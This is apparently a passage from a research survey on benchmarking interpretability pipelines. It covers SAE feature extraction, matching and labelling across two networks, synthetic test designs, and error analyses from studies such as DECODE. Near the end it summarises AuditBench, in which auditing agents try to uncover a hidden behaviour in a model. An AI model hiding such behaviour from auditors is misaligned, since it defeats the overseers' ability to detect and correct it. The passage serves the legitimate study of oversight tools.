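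These replacements require two networks for which the experimenter knows each feature's direction in both, which features they share, and what each feature means in words. Planted activations have no meanings in words, and the functions that Schwettmann and colleagues used to test labels don't come with activations.

An experimenter could combine the two by using real texts to determine when planted features fire. The experimenter would first choose a few thousand concepts, such as "a chess opening" or "a date in the wrong century", and mark where each occurs in a large collection of texts. Each concept gets one direction in A and another in B, or a direction in only one of them if it is exclusive. Wherever a concept occurs, the program adds its directions to the artificial activations. This is Jiralerspong and Bricken's generator with texts in place of the random draws. A language model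 can then label a latent from the texts on which it fires, and a grader can compare the label with the concept's description.

The settings should include the causes of error that simpler pairs leave out:

- Some shared concepts should be weaker in one network, to expose shrinkage.
- Some should fire in different contexts in the two networks, to expose decoupling.
- Some concepts should be special cases of others, such as negated and ordinary mentions of stopping, so that a label that is too broad counts as an error.
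- One version should have no exclusive concepts at all, which makes it a null pair with known features.

Marking the texts would be the hardest part. *SynthSAEBench* trains each SAE on 200 million samples, far too many for people to mark by hand. Simple rules, such as lists of words, could mark them with little computation but would restrict the test to simple concepts. A language model could mark subtler concepts, but the test would treat its mistakes as correct answers. The activations would still be artificial, so the test would be more reliable for showing how errors combine than for estimating how common they are in trained networks.

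### What existing studies reveal about the stages

No published benchmark appears to score extraction, matching and labelling on the same pair of networks. Early in 2026, Kempf and colleagues compared methods for model diffing and found no established criteria for evaluating such methods. The criteria they proposed apply to the finished statements that the methods produce. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about model internals, but list benchmarking among the field's open problems.

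The closest study of which stage causes an error covers a single network and has no matching stage. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers used a visual tool to diagnose the 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized Google model. For each latent they inspected, the tool showed texts that activate it, labels from three language models, and the labels' scores. Each researcher gave about 100 latents a final diagnosis by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

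All three attributed most of the failures to extraction. They classed 43–46% of the latents as firing on texts with no common pattern, and only 5–9% as having a clear pattern that the labels missed. These totals rely mostly on the classifier, which agreed poorly with a separate set of reference judgments. But when the researchers judged failures by hand, they also attributed most of them to the SAE (61 of 81, leaving aside a small group of latents that split one concept arbitrarily).

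The evidence is still only expert opinion. A latent that seems incoherent may follow a pattern that nobody noticed, and one researcher reversed three earlier verdicts after a closer look. The latents judged by hand were also not a random sample. Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the SAE instead of improving the labelling prompts, but they did not measure the effect of replacing either stage.

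Their study shows how an extraction error can get past the labelling stage. A simple rule based on label scores classified 58% of the incoherent latents as well-explained. One pair of latents had accurate labels but divided a concept arbitrarily. The first fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. If the pair were matched one to one against a dictionary with a single latent for all these words, one of the two would be left unmatched and reported as a false difference with an accurate label.

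The answer key can also be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned language models to describe features and had another model grade the descriptions against automatically written labels. A manual check of 100 descriptions that scored zero attributed only about 27% of the scores to errors by the describing model. It attributed 43.5% to poor automatic labels, 11% to mistakes by the judge, and 18% to features that fire too sparsely to predict. Poor labels and judging mistakes together therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent failures. A benchmark for all the stages would need descriptions fixed in advance, because labels produced by the same kind of pipeline would bring its errors into the answer key.

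An agent may fail to reach the right diagnosis even when its tools give it correct findings, a problem *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Access to an SAE gave little benefit, and a tool that steered the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. According to the paper, useful evidence may not help because the agent uses the tool too little, cannot distinguish the evidence from noise, or fails to form a hypothesis from it.

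Tests of this kind usually score a tool by its uplift, which is how much better an agent performs with the tool than without it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that predict a model's behaviour. Low uplift can mean that the tool's findings were wrong or that the agent misused correct ones. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by giving the agent a correct finding in place of the tool's output and counting how many diagnoses are still wrong.
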